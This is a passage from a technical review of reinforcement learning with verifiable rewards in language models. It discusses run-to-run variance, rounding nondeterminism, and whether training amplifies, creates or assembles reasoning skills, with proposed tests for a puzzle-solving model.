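Abdulsalam and colleagues report no repeat runs for the circuits, and most reward jumps in larger models also come from single runs. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used models small enough to repeat training hundreds of times. Their main model had 10.7 million parameters and learned from nine million games of a text puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the games showed a player switching tools in time, then trained the models with GRPO.

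Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. In 138 of the 210 runs where timely switching was rare, the model didn't learn to switch on any of the rules. In 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 on some of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. The researchers suggest that all the rules share one mechanism inside the network, but they didn't look for it.

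The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted the odds that a run would take off (learn more than half of the rules). When about 10 such groups were expected, one run in ten took off. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Near the middle of that range, runs with the same settings often had opposite outcomes, so "single runs can mislead in both directions".

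Some runs that seemed to have failed only needed more training. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly as predicted. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. But splitting a fixed budget into eight fresh starts reduced the number of seeds with any successful run from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

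The HAS run that stagnated on the full-pass reward may likewise just have had too few successes. But the threshold of 35 groups can't be applied to HAS, because that threshold changed with the learning rate and other settings even within the key-and-hammer puzzle.

In those runs, chance entered mainly through sampling. Ootani found that rounding errors alone can change the outcome of supervised grokking. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ootani trained a small network twice from each of 300 seeds, once on one processor thread and once on four, which changed only the order of the additions. For 49 seeds, the network grokked in only one of the two settings. With seed 57, for example, accuracy on unseen sums was 80% in one setting and 0% in the other.

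The overall rate hardly changed, with 74 of 300 runs grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the overall rates were again similar, at 86% and 85%. Ootani's early finding that the GPU suppressed grokking, with a rate of 45% against 95% on the CPU, did not hold up.

In RLVR, a rounding difference can change which token the model samples, and with it the rest of the answer, its reward and the next update. Even a rerun with the same seed on different hardware might therefore jump at a different time, or not at all. Ootani doesn't claim, however, that larger models are equally sensitive to rounding.

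## New procedure, amplified old one, or old parts assembled

Researchers disagree about what a model has learned when it goes from failing every HAS puzzle to solving nearly all of them. It might now often write solutions that it could previously write only rarely, it might have acquired a new procedure, or it might have learned to combine skills that it already had separately. The reward curve can look the same in all three cases. The explanations differ on what the model could do before the jump and what else it should be able to do afterwards.

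### What each camp claims

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR amplifies reasoning the base model already has. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find its correct answers more efficiently but gives it no new way of reasoning.

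Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, reach a similar but more qualified view. Their first subtitle said that RLVR "may not" escape its origin, which they later revised to "may or may not". They accept that training can make a correct answer with negligible probability likely enough to appear in practice, but object that this happens rarely and that trained models lose more solvable questions than they gain.

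On the other side, Sun and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning can "instill a procedure the model could not previously execute", and offer HAS as a case where it did. They cite earlier evidence from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that unusually long training let a small model solve puzzles on which its base model did poorly.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning assembles new skills from old ones. They count a skill as new if it combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. They borrow this idea from research on how people build larger skills from practised steps.

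| | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | enough samples contain complete solutions | gains stay close to what the base model sometimes solved |
| New procedure | no practical number of samples contains a solution | the procedure works on other problems that need it |
| Assembly | the parts appear, but rarely together | new combinations work unless a part is missing |

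Amplifying an old procedure and assembling old parts can overlap. Suppose a correct program needs five parts, and the base model gets each part right one time in ten, independently of the others. It then writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts on average. Training that makes these successes common amplifies a rare answer and also assembles parts the model could already produce.

### Why the starting probability is never exactly zero

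A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a language model has some chance of producing any finite text. Wu and colleagues start from this fact. Yue and colleagues concede that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, though, a random string matches a particular 200-token program only about once in 10¹⁰³⁵ attempts.

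Proofs that RLVR can't raise a success rate of exactly zero, such as the one by Rad and colleagues, therefore don't apply directly to a softmax model. The useful question is which solutions the model can reach in a feasible number of samples. For HAS, one natural choice for that number is the roughly 346,000 attempts the model made during its 450-step plateau. With a success rate of one in a billion, the model would almost certainly produce no correct program in that many attempts.

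Sampling settings can still reduce an output's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose the right next token has a 2% chance and a single wrong one has 98%. The temperature cuts the 2% to about 0.15%, and top-p then removes the token, so the model never picks it, however many times it samples. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during training, so the same token could still appear then.

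These settings might also hurt a trained model more, because its probabilities are more concentrated. Yue and colleagues checked this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's results with many attempts improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### What thousands of attempts reveal

Lucky guesses alone do not explain the crossing curves in Yue and colleagues' results. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts.

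They also tested whether trained models write answers that the base model finds unusual. Perplexity measures this. For an answer of T tokens it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

where each p is the probability that the base model gives to that token, given the problem and the answer so far. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model would have written exactly the same text. The trained model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were of a kind that the base model tends to write.

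This test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, and an average over tokens can hide a crucial step that the base model would rarely take. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million and the rest are routine, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never produce that answer.

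Wu and colleagues sampled much more heavily, with up to 8,192 attempts per question on their main benchmarks. The second of the two ProRL versions they tested solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved 793.

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, as with the prompts that Zhu and colleagues followed. Chance could explain many of the 48 losses, but it doesn't explain why gains outnumber losses 175 to 48, because comparing two identical models would give about as many gains as losses on average.

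The puzzles that ProRL's supporters emphasise gave mixed results. On one graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, as expected if training amplified an existing procedure. On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring a larger graph, the trained model still solved more problems than the original at the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made partly reliable subskills work together, which would be assembly, or taught the model to write its answers in the expected form.

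When the trained model solved competition problems that the base model could not, the solutions were already fairly predictable to the base model. Wu and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. It was 1.65 for problems that only the trained model solved and 5.98 for problems that neither model solved. The first group is very small, though. The first ProRL version gained only three problems on that benchmark.

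Training can take a network beyond its base model's limits. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. When Wu and colleagues trained one base model on worked solutions, its coverage stayed the same or increased on all six mathematics benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning on the same dataset reduced coverage on four of them.

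In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when they trained a much larger, trillion-parameter model with RLVR directly after pretraining. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening.

However, they use "discovery" to mean unlocking patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining, and they say that reinforcement learning can't invent a concept that pretraining lacked. That is closer to amplification than to the new procedure that Sun and colleagues claim. The early rise may also have had simpler causes. The reward included points for the right format, and the maximum answer length started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps, so more of the 1,024 answers could have become complete and readable without any change in their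 mathematics.

### Learning to apply one function to another's result

In most of these comparisons, nobody knows which skills the base model had. Yuan and colleagues controlled for this by inventing 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts « » around each character. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 to the result gives «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because func_15 leaves no identical neighbouring characters for func_16 to remove.

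They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the individual functions by rejection fine-tuning. The model saw the function definitions while it generated the training answers, but they removed the definitions from the prompts it then trained on, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, they split the functions into two sets, trained copies of this model in different ways on one set, and tested them on combinations of functions from the other.

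| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In another comparison, reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model never trained on more than two at once.

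In the control, shown in the first row, the model applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time after reinforcement learning on them. If it could chain them without extra errors, it would have solved about 73% of problems with three functions, since 0.9³ is 0.73. It solved almost none, so getting better at single functions did not by itself teach the model to combine them.

The mistakes also changed. In the first two rows of the table, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never did this, and its most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake inside a single function.

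Yuan and colleagues put more weight on how the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. With five functions, the trained model led the starting model by four percentage points at pass@1 and by about 25 at pass@1024. They call the growing gap clear evidence of a new skill, because amplification should make the gap shrink.

The gap between the trained and starting models need not shrink within that range. Suppose training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 1%. The gap is about one point with a single attempt and 90 points with 1,024, because the starting model still solves only about 10% of problems while the trained one solves nearly all. With 50,000 attempts, the gap almost disappears. Amplifying a rare success can therefore also produce a gap that is much wider at k = 1,024 than at k = 1. The base model might likewise catch up on HAS at a k much larger than 128.

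The transfer test is harder to explain as amplification of particular answers. In Countdown, a model must combine given integers into an expression that equals a target. A model with basic training in both Countdown and string functions solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions raised this to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, while reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no basic Countdown training failed completely, as we would expect if the skill is assembled from old parts and one is missing.

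Even so, Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already combine functions occasionally, scoring 5% on combinations of three. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a general habit of working through combinations step by step, which then worked on functions and numbers the model had not trained on.

### When composition did not appear

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got an apparently opposite result in *Select and Improve*. Their task was arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. A problem could ask for the result of several operations, or for the unknown number that the operations started from. In a composed problem, the answer to one part is used in the next. For instance, the first part might ask which number times 5 gives 5, and the second might ask which number added to that answer gives 1. The answers are 1 and 0.

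Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on composed problems with three to five parts. Accuracy improved substantially if the worked examples included two-part problems, but not at all if they included only the separate skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but does not create it, and say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

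Differences in the problems used for reinforcement learning help reconcile the two experiments. Yuan and colleagues included two-part problems, which their starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used problems with at least three parts, so a model that had never seen a two-part solution had no easier composed problems to practise on. Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph model likewise needed easier graphs that required the same search.

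Guessing may have made matters worse. With 11 possible answers, a guess is right about 9% of the time, so about half of all groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer. The model would then get frequent rewards unrelated to composition, much like the noisy updates in Huang and colleagues' theory. In the string task, by contrast, a guess is almost never right.

If this explanation is correct, reinforcement learning on two-part arithmetic problems should teach composition without any worked examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no such run, but if one failed, other differences would become more likely explanations. Their model was much smaller than the Llama model, and it had trained for up to 20 passes on 2,048 solutions in fixed formats, which may have made it unlikely to write anything else. Nested function calls are also common in programming text, so the Llama model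 was probably trained on many examples of how to evaluate them.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment shows how a fast rise can happen without a new procedure. They taught one model to solve problems both forwards and backwards, choosing between the methods at random. Each method suits one type of problem. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had learned which method to use for each type, and its accuracy on longer problems eventually rose from 47% to 96%. Models taught only one method ended at 51% and 58%.

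*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that a model has to practise combining skills. Its problems use operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting list items. A single-skill problem might ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem adds further operations, such as deleting the first item and then inserting another.

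Reinforcement learning on single operations improved performance on those operations but transferred poorly to sequences of them. Training on sequences improved performance on both. The pattern held for models from three families, and He and colleagues averaged three runs per condition in their main experiment.

They explain it with a bound. If the model makes errors on a fraction ε of single operations, its chance of failing a sequence of T operations is at most Cε. C is at least T, and it is larger when the single-operation training poorly covers the situations that arise in a sequence. With ten operations, perfect coverage and 1% errors, the model fails at most 10% of the time. If some situation is 20 times rarer in training than in the sequences, C can reach 200, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative.

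Training on sequences brought only modest gains on test problems that needed skills absent from the training tasks, such as working in several dimensions. This fits the view that reinforcement learning combines skills the model already has, though these problems were also harder in other ways.

### Transfer after a jump

Sun and colleagues ran their main transfer tests on the BouncingSim model, which had trained only on problems with one feature each, such as a rotating container or gravity. It solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of these features, compared with almost none before training.

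This looks like assembly, but better individual skills could produce the same numbers. If a model handles each of two features 10% of the time and a combination requires both, it succeeds on 1% of combinations. If training raises each rate to 80%, the model succeeds on 64%. Showing that the model also learned to combine features would require a control like Yuan and colleagues' single-function training.

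The result also seems to conflict with the findings of Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues, who saw poor transfer from single skills. Sun and colleagues think programs are easier to combine because the model can merge pieces of code. Another possibility is that even a one-feature simulation requires several parts to work together, including motion, collision detection and rebounds. Training on single features would then already have rewarded the model for assembling parts.

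Transfer weakened as problems became harder. Depending on the feature, success was 50–75% one difficulty level above the training problems and 15–50% two levels above. It fell to single digits at the hardest level tested. On qualitatively new motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly, success stayed near zero.

Sun and colleagues interpret this last failure as an inability to discover new principles. But if those problems change only the starting conditions, a fully correct simulator should solve them too. The model's programs may instead have worked for typical collisions and failed in special cases. Either way, the model had not learned a general procedure for simulating bouncing objects. Since training on BouncingSim began with some successes, its results can't show what the model learned on HAS.

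### Tests that could settle it for HAS

Before running any of the tests below, a researcher should check that the model's zero score isn't caused by answer format, since Wu and colleagues found that base models lost credit for spacing, fractions and stray symbols.

| Test | Status on Manufactoria |
|---|---|
| Score the final solutions under earlier versions of the model | the main text reports no such test |
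| Sample the earlier versions far more | 128 attempts per puzzle, base model only |
| Train on the rare early successes alone | the main text reports no such test |
| Try the trained model on other puzzle families | only transfer into HAS, from REGEX and COMPR |

Scoring costs least because it needs no new successes from the base model. One can sample correct programs from the trained model and calculate how likely the base model was to write each one. In principle, this even gives the base model's success rate:

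$$p_{\text{base}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{trained}}\left[R(y)\,\frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)}{P_{\text{trained}}(y)}\right]$$

Here y is a complete answer, and R(y) is 1 if its program is correct and 0 otherwise. If the ratio is typically e⁻¹², the base model would succeed about once in 160,000 attempts, and a training run can make that many. At e⁻⁴⁰, it would effectively never succeed in this way. The estimate tends to be too low because it misses correct programs that the base model might write but the trained model almost never does. A few answers with unusually high ratios can also dominate the estimate.

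The same calculation for the checkpoint saved after the warm-up would show which phase of training mattered. If the solutions were out of reach for the base model but not for the checkpoint, the warm-up made the decisive change, and the plateau may have been ordinary amplification. If they were still out of reach for the checkpoint, the model must have learned something essential during the plateau. Probabilities for individual tokens would also help test whether the model assembled old parts. If it did, the base model should assign high probability to most of a solution and low probability to the tokens where the parts meet, for example at the route that restarts a broken match.

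More sampling would check these estimates directly. To push the upper limit on the base model's average success rate down to one in a million takes about three million failures. The HAS training runs generated 768,000 answers in about three days, so this would take roughly 12 days on the same processors, and less without the training updates. The post-warm-up checkpoint should need far fewer. At a success rate of 0.01%, 100,000 attempts would give about ten correct programs. (Counts from later checkpoints would also supply the data for the plot of 1/p.)

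The kind of puzzle those programs solve would matter. For the pattern RRRR, a blue segment always sends the search back to the beginning. For BRBRR, a robot that has matched BRBR and then meets another blue must go back only to BRB. A model that solves only patterns like RRRR has part of the method, while one that also solves BRBRR probably has all of it.

The third test would be to fine-tune the post-warm-up checkpoint on its own rare successes, with no further reinforcement learning. If the model then solved new patterns of every kind, the method was already present when the plateau began, as amplification implies. A failure would be harder to interpret, because imitation can also copy harmless or lucky mistakes, as it did in the rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues. For comparison, a second copy of the checkpoint would be fine-tuned on the same number of correct programs from the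 fully trained model. If only the second copy learned the task, the early successes probably lacked something that the later ones had.

To test transfer, the trained HAS model could be given puzzles that use its search differently. One puzzle might require the program to accept a tape only if the pattern appears twice, so it must repeat the search after the first match. Another might require the tape to end with the pattern, so the program must keep searching after each match. A model that had only memorised a template for HAS would fail both. Success would show that the model could adapt the search, but the base model and the post-warm-up checkpoint would also need to be tested, since either might already solve some of these puzzles.
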